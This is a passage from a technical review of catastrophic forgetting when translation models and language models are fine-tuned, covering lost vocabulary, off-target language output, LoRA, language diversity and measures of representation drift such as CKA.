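After fine-tuning on law, the German model lost 7% of the reference tokens by this measure and 4.7 points of BLEU. After fine-tuning on the Koran, it lost 25% and 22.3 points, from a starting BLEU of 35.3. Saunders and DeNeefe argue that BLEU and COMET do not capture harmful vocabulary changes well, because ForgetGenUse did not correlate significantly with either across the eight domains. Their figures only weakly support this. Within each language pair, the three measures rank the domains in almost the same order, and the correlation weakens only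 when they pool German-to-English with English-to-Japanese. ForgetGenUse is mainly useful for identifying the lost words.

Some of the replacements for those words were acceptable synonyms, such as *pleased* for *satisfied*, but others were errors. After training on medical text, the model wrote *million* for *billion*; the medical data contained *million* 464 times and *billion* never. After training on software text, it replaced *Trump* with *Donald*, although every *Donald* in the software data was either the computer scientist Donald Knuth or part of a name like McDonald. After training on the Koran, it replaced *Internet* with *web*, which in the Koran data refers only to a spider's web and translates a different German word. A word's presence in the new translations was enough to make it more likely in unrelated sentences, as one would expect from changes in the output layer, each row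 of which affects one word's score in every context.

The models were most likely to lose words that were missing from the new data. The Koran model lost 60% of the tokens absent from its new data and 17% of those present. The law model lost 27% and 7%, and the subtitles model lost 11% and 9%.

Saunders and DeNeefe next looked for a property of the data that explained why the Koran did so much more damage than law. The number of sentence pairs did not correlate significantly with the loss of BLEU or COMET. Cutting the other German datasets down to the size of the Koran increased the damage, but only to between 10.4 and 14.4 BLEU points. Very short sentences were harmful in one case, where training on the shortest subtitles lowered BLEU by 30.4 points. Removing badly aligned sentence pairs eliminated about half of that loss. The best predictor was target vocabulary coverage, the share of the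 model's vocabulary that occurs at least once in the new translations, which was 23% for the Koran and 59% for law. Lower coverage went with more forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.9 for COMET and 0.7 for BLEU. However, small datasets have low coverage and also repeat more often in 20,000 steps, so the two effects are hard to separate. Cutting all the datasets to one size only partly solves this.

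They tested coverage more directly by mixing general data into the fine-tuning set. Their method, Minimal Mix-in, adds a general sentence pair only if its translation contains a token that the set still lacks. This added 8,500 to 22,800 pairs, less than a tenth of the mixture except in the two smallest domains. The table shows the average BLEU lost on general text and gained on the new domain.

| General data added | Lost, German–English | Lost, English–Japanese | Gained, German–English | Gained, English–Japanese |
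|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Minimal Mix-in | 2.2 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Same number of pairs, random | 2.8 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| As many pairs as the domain data, random | 1.5 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Adding a small amount of general text prevented most of the forgetting and kept nearly all of the gain in the new domain. But random pairs did about as well as pairs chosen for coverage, though they raised coverage to only about 65–70% of the vocabulary, compared with 95–97%. Saunders and DeNeefe point out that both methods covered at least 98% of the words in the test set, so most of the extra words in Minimal Mix-in did not appear in the test. With much smaller additions, under 1% of the data in most domains, choosing pairs to cover the test vocabulary helped somewhat, and the German model lost 3.9 points instead of 5.0. Much of the benefit probably comes from including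 any general text at all, since this puts a term for the old data back into the loss.

### Where the two studies agree and what neither explains

Han and colleagues and Saunders and DeNeefe agree that fine-tuning disproportionately damages words absent from the new data, that much of this damage is avoidable, and that rare words can also suffer. For example, *satisfied* occurred three times in the Koran data and *pleased* 90 times, and the model switched to *pleased*. Earlier work on translation models also points to the output layer. In *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Gu and Feng (2020) found that freezing this layer best preserved BLEU on general text without reducing it in the new domain. A direct test of the Adam mechanism in translation is still missing, because Han and colleagues did not study translation and Saunders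 and DeNeefe did not vary the optimizer. Repeating the eight fine-tuning runs with a larger $\varepsilon$ for the output layer would provide that test.

The push on absent words cannot by itself explain which of them a model loses. In three of Han and colleagues' Korean runs, 66–81% of the movement of absent tokens' rows, measured by squared distance, was in a single shared direction, so these tokens' scores fall largely together. Yet the Koran model stopped writing *England*, usually replacing it with *United Kingdom*, and kept writing *genes*, although neither word occurs in the Koran data. The difference seems to depend on the available alternatives. *Kingdom* occurs ten times in that data and fits where *England* would go, while the nearest alternative to *genes* was *species*, which is rare there and a poor substitute. Predicting which words a model will lose therefore requires knowing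 which alternatives the new data has strengthened, as well as which words it lacks.

Some forgetting happens without any missing words. Nearly all the words in the general test set also occur in the subtitles, but fine-tuning on subtitles still lowered the German model's score by 5.7 BLEU points. The English instructions in Alpaca caused forgetting mainly in the body of the network. In Liu and Niehues's Llama 3 experiment, the fine-tuned model wrote most translations in the wrong language even though both languages of each pair occurred in the new data. Missing vocabulary is unlikely to be the cause there; interference in the body of the network is more plausible. Neither study tested translation from a source language that the new data lacks. In that case, the new data can contain every word of the translation, and the damage would lie in how the model processes the source sentence, before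 the output layer.

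## Which languages a fine-tuned model forgets

Studies disagree about which translation directions get worse after fine-tuning, and whether any must. Early work on dedicated translation models reported severe losses. Bérard (2021), in *Continual Learning in Multilingual NMT via Language-Specific Embeddings*, added Greek to an encoder-decoder model for 20 languages, using only Greek-to-English sentence pairs. Training just the vectors of the Greek tokens gave a BLEU of 38.9 into English and an average of 18.8 into the 19 other languages. Training small extra modules in the encoder as well raised the score into English to 41.0 but lowered the average for the other languages to 0.6. Liu and Niehues cite several later studies in which pretrained translation models lost almost all ability to translate in directions missing from the new data.

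Results for language models are mixed. Richburg and Carpuat (2024), in *How Multilingual Are Large Language Models Fine-Tuned for Translation?*, compared Llama 2 with Tower, a family of models that other researchers built by training Llama 2 further on translation. They tested 132 directions among 12 languages, six of which Tower's builders had targeted. Tower's average COMET score was higher than Llama 2's even for directions that involved none of those six languages. Zan, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Building Accurate Translation-Tailored LLMs with Language Aware Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA on 12,000 sentence pairs that matched English with German, Chinese or Korean. When they prompted it to translate among German, Chinese and Korean, 92.5% of the output was in the wrong language.

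Part of this disagreement comes from the reference models. Liu and Niehues count Zan and colleagues' result as a sign of forgetting, but before fine-tuning LLaMA wrote 99.8% of these translations in the wrong language and had a BLEU of 0.3, so it had almost nothing to forget. In Zan and colleagues' second experiment, on ten other unseen directions, the share of translations in the wrong language fell from 83.0% to 41.9% and BLEU rose from 1.6 to 15.7.

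Llama 2 was also a weak starting point, which makes average gains easy to get. Richburg and Carpuat's results also include a long tail of failures that are not visible in the averages, some scoring below Llama 2's mean. Even after fine-tuning, only about 40% of the translations into Icelandic were in Icelandic. Because Richburg and Carpuat compared finished models, they could not separate the effects of the monolingual text, the parallel text and the instructions in Tower's training.

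### Model size and the amount of new data

Liu and Niehues fine-tuned two sizes of M2M-124, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, using a small and a large dataset. The small dataset had 117,000 sentence pairs between English and Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian or Chinese. The large one was the set of 54 million pairs with Javanese, Malay and Tagalog.

With the small dataset, the models forgot little, except for Llama 3 on unseen pairs. With the large dataset, every model forgot more, and the M2M-124 models fell close to zero BLEU in some translation directions. The smaller model in each family forgot more than the larger one. On unseen pairs such as Javanese to Tagalog, the smaller M2M-124 dropped from 60.5 to 53.0 COMET, while the larger one improved.

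The two datasets also differ in their languages and quality, so Liu and Niehues repeated the experiment with samples of the large one. With 12,000 sentences per language pair, most directions scored about the same as before fine-tuning. With 120,000, scores fell, particularly for translation into languages absent from the data. With 1.2 million, they fell severely, though less than with the full dataset. Liu and Niehues conclude that the size of the model relative to the amount of fine-tuning data is a primary cause of forgetting.

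Their experiment does not separate the amount of data from the length of training. They stopped each run when validation loss stopped improving, and a larger dataset usually allows more updates before that happens. Saunders and DeNeefe, who fixed the number of updates at 20,000, found the opposite effect, with smaller subsets of a dataset causing more damage. Both results can hold if damage grows with the number of updates and, for a fixed number of updates, with how often the same sentences repeat. Comparing two fine-tuned models therefore requires knowing how many updates each received, as well as how many sentences.

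Even a dedicated translation model can be fine-tuned on a very small dataset without forgetting other languages. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, trained NLLB-200 on about 1,000 English sentences and report no forgetting in held-out languages. Their method also penalised departures from the original model's output, so the small dataset may not be the only reason.

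Using a larger model does not protect every ability from forgetting. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, fine-tuned language models of 7 to 65 billion parameters on parallel text and tested skills such as writing in a formal or informal tone and adapting to examples in the prompt. At every model size, most of these skills got worse after as few as 18,000 training examples, while general translation quality improved. The effect of size that Liu and Niehues found therefore applies to translation into and out of other languages, and may not extend to following style instructions.

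### Language tokens and written instructions

On the large dataset, M2M-124 lost the most translation quality when translating into Indonesian, which it had not seen in fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model of similar size, lost much less. Liu and Niehues attribute the difference to how each model receives the name of the target language, as a token in M2M-124 and as a written instruction in Qwen.

Bérard's experiment shows that a language token can stop working even though its vector stays the same. Every training example contained the token for "into English", so the vectors of the other 19 language tokens received no gradient. The decoder was also frozen, so the damage must have come from the encoder modules, which learned to process Greek text only in combination with the English token. When Bérard added 1,000 sentence pairs for each of the other languages, the average BLEU into those languages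 returned to 18.2, and Greek to English stayed at 40.9. Even 100 machine-translated sentences per language brought the average to 17.4. The frozen decoder could still write French or Korean, and a few examples were enough to reconnect the tokens with those languages.

A written instruction uses ordinary words that the model has met in many contexts. Fine-tuning on "from English to Malay" and "from English to Tagalog" also gives the model practice in using whatever language name comes last, which may help it with "to Indonesian". To test whether this protects the model, Liu and Niehues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B a second time with M2M-124's token format in place of instructions. These are the average scores for the four directions into Indonesian, and the scores for English to Indonesian alone:

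| Qwen2.5-0.5B | COMET, average | BLEU, average | COMET, from English | BLEU, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 64.0 | 8.0 | 71.6 | 11.8 |
| Fine-tuned with instructions | 65.3 | 6.8 | 80.9 | 19.2 |
| Fine-tuned with language tokens | 60.9 | 5.2 | 72.1 | 14.0 |

Instructions did better than tokens on every measure, though average BLEU still fell from 8.0 to 6.8 with instructions. When translating from English, the model with tokens scored slightly higher than before fine-tuning, so the tokens limited its gain rather than making it forget. The comparison with M2M-124 is also imperfect because M2M-124 learned its tokens during its original training, whereas Qwen was trained on the token format only in fine-tuning, without examples for Indonesian. The experiment is good evidence that instructions carry over better to a language missing from the data, but weaker evidence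 about why M2M-124 collapsed.

### False links between source and target languages

Written instructions can also fail, mainly for unseen language pairs. This is surprising because the model was trained on both languages. Liu and Niehues attribute it to the central role of English in the data. If the data pairs German and Czech only with English, in both directions, then every German source sentence has an English translation. The model can therefore predict the output language from the source alone and ignore the instruction. When a user later asks for a translation from German to Czech, the model writes English.

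According to this account, the other groups of directions should be safer. An unseen source language has no link to any output language. English occurred as a source with several target languages, so the model still needs the instruction to choose between them. Directions such as Malay to Indonesian remain at risk, where the source language occurred only with English and the target language did not occur at all.

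Llama 3, fine-tuned on the small dataset, fits the prediction. Liu and Niehues first wrote all instructions in English, then in a second run wrote each one in the target language, so a request for a Czech translation was in Czech. The unseen source and target languages were Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian, always paired with English.

| Directions | COMET before | English instructions | Target-language instructions | Correct language before | English instructions | Target-language instructions |
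|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.9 | 81.4 | 81.7 | 97.9% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Unseen pair | 63.8 | 57.2 | 70.9 | 85.1% | 22.1% | 82.0% |
| Unseen source | 81.1 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 97.9% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Unseen target | 71.8 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 93.5% | 94.1% | 95.1% |

With English instructions, only the unseen pairs got worse. Translation into Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian improved by almost eight points, although the new data contained none of these languages. Instructions in the target language nearly restored the share of output in the correct language and raised COMET above its starting level, without making other translations worse. This is plausibly because the instruction is now always in the output language, which gives the model a cue that is as reliable as the source language but still correct when the user asks for German to Czech.

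Before fine-tuning, a pretrained language model shows little sign of links between particular source and target languages. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, modelled the BLEU score of each translation direction as an overall average plus one number for the source language and one for the target language. This accounted for 93% of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B and 88% in Aya-23-8B, another multilingual model, so the particular combination of languages mattered little. If a fine-tuned model translates well from German to English and from English to Czech but fails from German to Czech, it has probably acquired a false link between source and target languages.

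Models do not always learn the false link when the data would allow it. Qwen2.5-7B hardly forgot anything when Liu and Niehues trained it on the same small dataset. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a million sentence pairs between English and Spanish, half in each direction. Every English source sentence had a Spanish translation, so the model could have learned to translate English into Spanish whatever language the prompt requested. Yet its German–English scores, averaged over both directions, barely moved, from 87.6 to 87.4 COMET and from 37.3 to 37.2 BLEU. Frequent output in Spanish would have lowered the BLEU score far more.

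One difference is how well the models translated in these directions before fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 was already good at English to German, whereas Llama 3 had an average BLEU of only 10.9 on the unseen pairs. Liu and Niehues suggest that fine-tuning speeds up the loss of directions between two languages other than English, which are weak because most pretraining text is English. But models can also lose directions they were good at. Gain and colleagues' English-to-German training destroyed good English-to-French translation in a model with three billion parameters. How well the model translated in a direction before fine-tuning and how large it is relative to the data probably both matter.

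### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Many practitioners expect LoRA to limit forgetting, and Biderman and colleagues found that it did in models adapted to code and mathematics (*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, 2024). Liu and Niehues found no such advantage in translation. Their explanation is that the models could already translate well, so fine-tuning had to change them less than it would for code or mathematics, and LoRA's restriction made less difference.

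The direct comparison covers only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and two choices may have put LoRA at a disadvantage. Liu and Niehues applied LoRA to all parts of attention and to the feed-forward layers, because applying it to fewer parts had given weaker results on the supervised directions. They also lowered the learning rate for full fine-tuning to a fifth of the default, because training was unstable at higher rates.

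Scholz and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two findings, because they measured several kinds of ability in the same models. After Spanish–English training, full fine-tuning and LoRA gave almost the same translation quality, 87.0 and 86.9 COMET. The average score on eight general tests, which include mathematics and coding, fell half as much with LoRA (from 66.8 to 61.3) as with full fine-tuning (from 66.8 to 55.8). But LoRA gave almost no protection on requests to control the formality, grammatical gender or length of a translation, where the average fell from 71.1 to 33.2 with LoRA and to 32.3 with full fine-tuning.

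Scholz and colleagues hypothesize that translation training keeps changing the weights behind these controls because the model uses them on translation prompts. The same reasoning would apply to translation between other languages. If they are right, LoRA protects abilities that have little to do with translation but not the closely related ones that a translation team cares about.

### How many languages the new data contains

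If a false link forms because each source language has only one target, training data with more language combinations should prevent it. Stap and Monz (2025) tested this in *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation*, using the same 12 languages as Richburg and Carpuat. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Tower model, taken before its instruction training, on professional translations of 1,997 sentences. They trained one version on 10 directions, between English and five other languages, a second on all 30 directions among those six languages, and a third on all 132 directions among the 12. They scored the translations with a version of COMET that gives zero to output in the wrong language.

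The version with 30 directions is the most informative about unseen languages, because its fine-tuning data left out six of the 12 languages. In directions with one of those six, the share of output in the wrong language fell from 44% before fine-tuning to 13% after. In directions with two of them, it fell from 65% to 31%, and COMET rose from 0.253 to 0.490. Off-target output between unseen languages was also substantially lower than in the version with 10 directions. This is consistent with the false-link account, since German has five possible target languages in the larger set instead of one. The improvement on unseen languages differs from the preliminary experiments of Liu and Niehues, who found severe losses in directions where neither language occurred in the data. The Tower model was poor at these directions to begin with, and Stap and Monz used far less data.

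The version trained on 132 directions produced no off-target output, but its training had covered every direction in the test. On the 30 directions among the original six languages, it scored 0.880, against 0.876 for the version trained on only 10 directions. Specialising in fewer directions brought no benefit, but the difference of 0.004 is too small to show that diversity helped, as human raters would be unlikely to confirm it. Increasing the number of directions to 272 changed the score on these 30 directions by −0.003 and the score between previously unseen languages by +0.01, so the benefits had levelled off.

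Stap and Monz also tried to get the same effect by restricting how far the weights move, but neither LoRA nor ten times stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, improved translation in the unseen directions. Their experiments do not separate the effect of adding directions from the effect of adding data, because each direction came with about 2,000 examples and the total grew from about 20,000 to 264,000. Keeping the total fixed while varying the number of directions would separate the two. Their datasets are also small compared with those of Liu and Niehues, so it is unclear whether a wide mix of languages prevents collapse when each one has millions of sentences.

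### How closely the languages are related

Teams often add a related language to the fine-tuning data, hoping it will help. Louchheim, Sotnichenko and colleagues (2025), in *Using Encipherment to Isolate Conditions for the Successful Fine-tuning*, asked which matters, shared grammar or shared vocabulary. Real related languages usually share both, so they made artificial ones by replacing every token in a text with another according to a fixed random table. Applying two different tables to Spanish gives two languages with identical grammar and no common words. Applying the same table to Spanish and Portuguese keeps their shared vocabulary but makes both languages new to the model.

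Researchers fine-tuned the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 on pairs of similar languages together and compared this with fine-tuning on each language separately. When the languages shared only grammar, joint training added less than one chrF point. When they shared vocabulary, it often added more than five, although German and Dutch gained less than Spanish and Portuguese or Czech and Slovak, two pairs with more tokens in common. Across all pairs of Europarl languages in Latin script, the correlation between vocabulary distance and the gain from joint training was −0.47, so vocabulary distance accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in that gain.

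Louchheim and colleagues measured gains in the languages they trained on, not losses in others. Their result suggests that a language sharing many tokens with the new data is partly protected from forgetting, because those tokens keep occurring as correct answers. Gain and colleagues' Hindi-to-English model improved on Bengali, which is related to Hindi but has a different script, and got worse on Tamil, which belongs to another language family. This shows that relatedness can matter without much shared vocabulary.

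A model can forget a language closely related to its fine-tuning languages if it misinterprets the language token. Indonesian is very similar to Malay, so training on Malay should help with it, and Qwen2.5-0.5B did gain more than nine COMET points from English to Indonesian. But both M2M-124 models lost at least ten COMET points when translating into Indonesian. Relatedness also protects a language only if the base model was trained on enough of it. Icelandic is a Germanic language like German and Dutch, which Tower's training covered, but Llama 2 had been trained on very little Icelandic, and the Tower models often answered in another language.

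Training order can also make a language appear more or less harmful than it is. *What Causes Knowledge Loss in Multilingual Language Models?* (2025) examined models trained on one language after another. The worst forgetting was associated with Chinese, in both scripts, and Japanese, particularly when they came late in the sequence. Some languages may have seemed to preserve earlier knowledge only because they came before these. A team that adds languages in several rounds should therefore test the old translation directions after each round, and try more than one order before blaming a particular language.

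## Measuring how far internal representations have moved

The amount of representation drift between the reference model and the fine-tuned one depends heavily on which sentences, layers and token positions an engineer compares, and on the formula they use to calculate it.

### Sentences and reference model

The fixed sentence set should include every language that fine-tuning may have harmed, because drift on English news is weak evidence of drift on Indonesian. FLORES is also convenient here because its content is the same in every language, so content cannot explain a difference in drift between Indonesian and Hindi. The sentences should not appear in the fine-tuning data, and they must stay the same in every comparison. *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient* (Tonmoy, 2026) found that one common score depended on the chosen inputs, so values from different sets are not comparable.

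*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) shows that which training method drifts least can depend on the test inputs and the reference model. Wu trained a 48-layer language model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, using three methods. The first updated only a large lookup table of short token sequences built into the model, the second kept training a single LoRA, and the third trained a new LoRA for each language and merged it into the weights. On general maths problems, with drift measured from the original model, the lookup table caused the least drift (26%, against 64% for the merged LoRAs and 97% for the single LoRA). On held-out examples of the seven languages, with drift measured from the point at which the model had just learned each one, the merged LoRAs caused the least drift (30%), and the lookup table caused about as much as the single LoRA (39%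 and 38%). Only the second measure tracked forgetting.

As with quality scores, the released version is the right reference for any language it could already translate. If a team added a language in an earlier round of fine-tuning, the reference for that language should be the model after that round, because earlier movement includes learning the language. The drift from separate rounds cannot be added up, because later movements can cancel earlier ones. In Wu's experiment with the single LoRA, drift on maths was 75% after three languages, 67% after five and 97% after seven.

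### Layers and token positions

In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder's output and the decoder's final representation are the natural places to start. The engineer should record the decoder's representation after the last normalisation step, because the output layer multiplies that vector. Measuring only one can mislead. In *When Adaptation Hurts* (2026), a study of image segmentation, most fine-tuning methods largely preserved the encoder's representations, while similarity dropped much more sharply in the decoder.

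In a language model, the engineer records representations of the source tokens and the output positions from the same stack of layers. Both models need the same prompt, including the name of the target language. Measurements at intermediate layers show where the change grows. For the single LoRA, Wu measured drift on maths of 13% after the first layer, 139% after the 36th and 100% after the last. The peak does not prove that layer 36 caused the damage, because each layer passes on changes from earlier layers and can undo some of them.

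In the decoder, both models must receive the same reference translation as input. If each model continued from its own output, their inputs would differ after the first differing word, and the measurement would count that difference as drift. However, a few words of correct Indonesian show the model which language to continue in, so a model that would have answered in English may look less damaged at later positions than it is. The position just before the first output word does not have this problem, so drift there should be reported separately. For the single LoRA, Wu found a drift on maths of 97% at the last token of the prompt and 50–63% at four points within the answer.

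Fine-tuning seldom changes the vocabulary, so the tokens usually match one to one and an engineer can compare their vectors directly. Averaging all the token vectors in a sentence first is simpler, but opposite movements then cancel. If one token moves by (1, 0) and another by (−1, 0), the average does not move. In language models it also makes sense to leave out the first token, because its vector is often many times longer than the others and can dominate a total.

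### Distance, angle and length

Let $h_i$ be the vector for input $i$ in the reference model and $h'_i$ the vector for the same input after fine-tuning. Relative drift is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \lVert h'_i-h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i\rVert^2}}$$

The squared lengths of the three vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 4. Rotating the vectors by 90 degrees gives (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). Their squared distances from the original vectors are 2, 2 and 4, so the relative drift is $\sqrt{8/4}$, or 141%. Adding (2, 0) to each original vector moves it by a distance of 2, so the relative drift is $\sqrt{12/4}$, or 173%. Relative drift can exceed 100%, and it does not measure lost knowledge.

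Relative drift has two weaknesses. First, it depends on how far the vectors lie from zero. If all three vectors had started 100 units further to the right, adding (2, 0) would have given a drift of 2%, although the scores from any fixed output layer would have changed by exactly as much as before. Second, long vectors count for more than short ones. When Wu trained only the lookup table, the overall drift on maths was 26%, but the median drift of a single problem was 13% and one in twenty exceeded 58%. Reporting the median and the upper end alongside the total prevents a few sentences from deciding the result.

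Cosine similarity measures only the angle between the old vector and the new one:

$$c=\frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the direction is the same and 0 if the vectors are at right angles, and it ignores length entirely. With $q=\lVert h'\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$, the ratio of new to old length, the squared relative drift of one vector splits exactly into a part for length and a part for direction:

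$$\frac{\lVert h'-h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}=(q-1)^2+2q(1-c)$$

Adding (2, 0) to (1, 0) gives (3, 0), so $q$ is 3, $c$ is 1, and the whole squared change of 4 comes from length. Adding (2, 0) to (0, 1) gives (2, 1), and about 1.5 of the 4 comes from length and 2.5 from direction. If the output layer has no bias terms, making a vector longer multiplies every token's score by the same factor and keeps their order, whereas changing its direction can put a different token first. In Wu's experiment, direction accounted for more than 96% of the squared drift on general text with every method.

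### Comparing the arrangement of the vectors

The measures so far compare each vector with its own earlier version. Other measures compare how the sentences lie relative to one another, and the most widely used is linear CKA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. Put the old vectors in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the new ones in the rows of $Y$, and subtract from every column its average. Then

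$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An equivalent recipe is easier to picture. For each model, make a table of the dot products between every pair of sentences, and compute the cosine similarity between the two tables. Rotating all the vectors leaves every dot product the same. Adding (2, 0) to each has no effect either, because subtracting the column averages removes it. CKA is therefore exactly 1 in both examples.

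Even if fine-tuning left the output layer unchanged, its results would differ. Suppose the layer has two tokens, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the vector (1, 0), the first token scores 1 and the second scores 0. The rotation turns this vector into (0, 1), so the second token scores higher. The second token also scores higher for the original vector (0, 1), but the addition turns that vector into (2, 1), which gives the first token the higher score.

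A nearest-neighbour overlap score looks at local structure. For each of $n$ sentences, find the $k$ sentences whose vectors are closest in the reference model, $N_k(i)$, and in the fine-tuned model, $N'_k(i)$. The score is the average share that the two lists have in common:

$$\text{overlap}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)|}{k}$$

Tonmoy used ten neighbours and found that other values between 5 and 50 changed the score by at most 4.6 points. The overlap does not detect movements, however large, that leave a sentence's neighbours unchanged, and it depends on which sentences are available as neighbours. If those sentences are in several languages, the overlap can also show whether an Indonesian sentence is still close to its own translations.

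The table gives the results for the three example vectors and, for comparison, the results when every length is doubled. The overlap uses straight-line distance and one nearest neighbour.

| Measure | Rotate by 90° | Add (2, 0) | Double the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drift | 141% | 173% | 100% |
| Average cosine similarity | 0 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 |

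Procrustes distance and SVCCA also often appear in the literature. Procrustes distance finds the rotation or reflection that brings the old vectors as close as possible to the new ones, then measures the remaining distance. SVCCA keeps only the directions in which the vectors vary most, then finds the combinations of them that correlate best between the two models. It is insensitive to more changes than CKA, because stretching one of the kept directions doesn't affect the score. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score unaffected by all such stretching is useless when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are sentences, because it then generally gives the same result for any data.

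A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict one property of a sentence, such as its language or topic, from the representations at one layer. Training a probe on the old representations and testing it on the new ones shows whether the property is still encoded in the same way. Training a new probe on the new representations shows whether the information is there at all, though the model may no longer use it. A probe gives no information about properties it was not trained to predict. Its training can also distort the result. Tonmoy found accuracy differences of up to 28.5 points on identical representations, depending on how much training data the probe had and how its settings were chosen, and recommends using all the available data and choosing the settings by cross-validation.

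### Criticism of CKA and the replies

A few sentences can determine the CKA of a whole set. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving part of the data far enough in one direction lowers CKA to a value that depends mainly on how much of the data stayed in place. If only (1, 0) moves very far in the earlier example, CKA falls towards 0.47. With thousands of inputs, one distant outlier can bring it close to zero. Davari and colleagues also took a network trained to classify photographs and moved its final representations of one class away from the rest. CKA quickly dropped to about zero, but a single linear classifier could still label more than 90% of both versions correctly.

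If fine-tuning shifts all the Indonesian sentences in a fixed multilingual set by the same vector, CKA over the whole set may fall sharply. CKA on Indonesian alone would stay at 1, because CKA subtracts the average and so removes the shared shift. That shift could well be what makes a model answer in the wrong language. A careful analysis therefore computes CKA for each language and separately reports how far each language's average vector has moved.

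Davari and colleagues also showed that CKA can change without much change in what a network does. They trained an image classifier to produce almost any pattern of CKA scores between its layers, including pictures of a carrot and a goblin, while its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that language models also learned to lower their CKA with each other while their outputs stayed very similar. These networks were trained to manipulate the score, unlike networks in ordinary fine-tuning. Davari and colleagues write that some of the problematic changes do not necessarily occur in many applications. They do not want to discredit CKA, but they recommend using several measures together.

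The opposite fault, a high CKA despite real damage, is more worrying when looking for forgetting. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted the directions in which the last-layer representations of BERT, a language model, varied least. They counted a change as detectable if it exceeded the difference between two models trained with different random seeds. CKA reached that level only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a probe for the sentiment of film reviews had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%. CKA depends on squared products, so the few directions with the greatest variation dominate it. It also responds weakly to small changes of any kind. According to *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), the fall in CKA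 grows with the square of the size of the change, so halving the change cuts the fall to about a quarter.

Ding and colleagues then ranked the measures by how well they matched differences in what the representations could do. CKA did better here. On their language tests, the average rank correlation was 0.58 for Procrustes distance and 0.56 for CKA. CKA was the best measure when the representations came from different layers and clearly the worst when the researchers had deleted directions. No measure did well on the hardest tests, which compared the measures with differences in accuracy on unusual inputs between models trained with different seeds.

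CKA can make any two models look alike if it is computed on too few sentences. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between two unrelated sets of random vectors, with 200 samples and 8,192 numbers per vector. With so many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so both tables of dot products have large entries on the diagonal, where each sample is paired with itself, and small ones elsewhere. For such data the score is roughly $d/(d+n)$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $n$ the number of samples. A thousand samples and vectors of 4,096 numbers would still give about 0.80. The inflation is smaller for real representations, which vary mostly in a few directions. A debiased version of CKA, which sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the formula to compensate, reduced the score from 0.976 to 0.001.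 It takes no extra computation, so there is little reason to use the original.

Even debiased CKA scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. Tang and colleagues compared seven language models, none derived from another, and found debiased scores between 0.61 and 0.80. In another test, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was slightly more similar to Qwen2.5-7B, an unrelated model (0.685), than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). A CKA of 0.75 between a translation model and its fine-tuned version would therefore indicate a large change, even though the number looks high. A useful baseline is the CKA between two fine-tuning runs that differ only in random seed.

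The strongest reply to the critics is a broader benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), which tested 24 similarity measures on 14 kinds of network, using six tests. Some tests checked whether similarity matched differences in the models' predictions, and others checked whether a measure could tell apart models trained in different ways, for instance on correct or random labels. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs, and no measure did well everywhere. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a related score, distance correlation, for language.

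In Klabunde and colleagues' tests on BERT models that classified film reviews, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.48 with how much the predictions differed, but −0.06 with the difference in accuracy. CKA could indicate that two models behaved differently but not that one was worse. The models were classifiers, and the tests covered only the last layer, so the ranking may not hold for a translation encoder. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) reports better results than plain CKA on the same benchmark with variants that compare sentences at several scales or combine several layers.

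### When a score should ignore rotation

Rotating a network's representations doesn't change the CKA score, and whether that is a fault depends on what the engineer is comparing. Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA for networks trained separately from different random starting points. Position 7 of a vector in one such network doesn't correspond to position 7 in the other, because swapping two positions along with their weights leaves the computation unchanged. A direct distance between their vectors would be meaningless, and it can't be computed when the vectors have different lengths, as in a small and a large version of NLLB-200.

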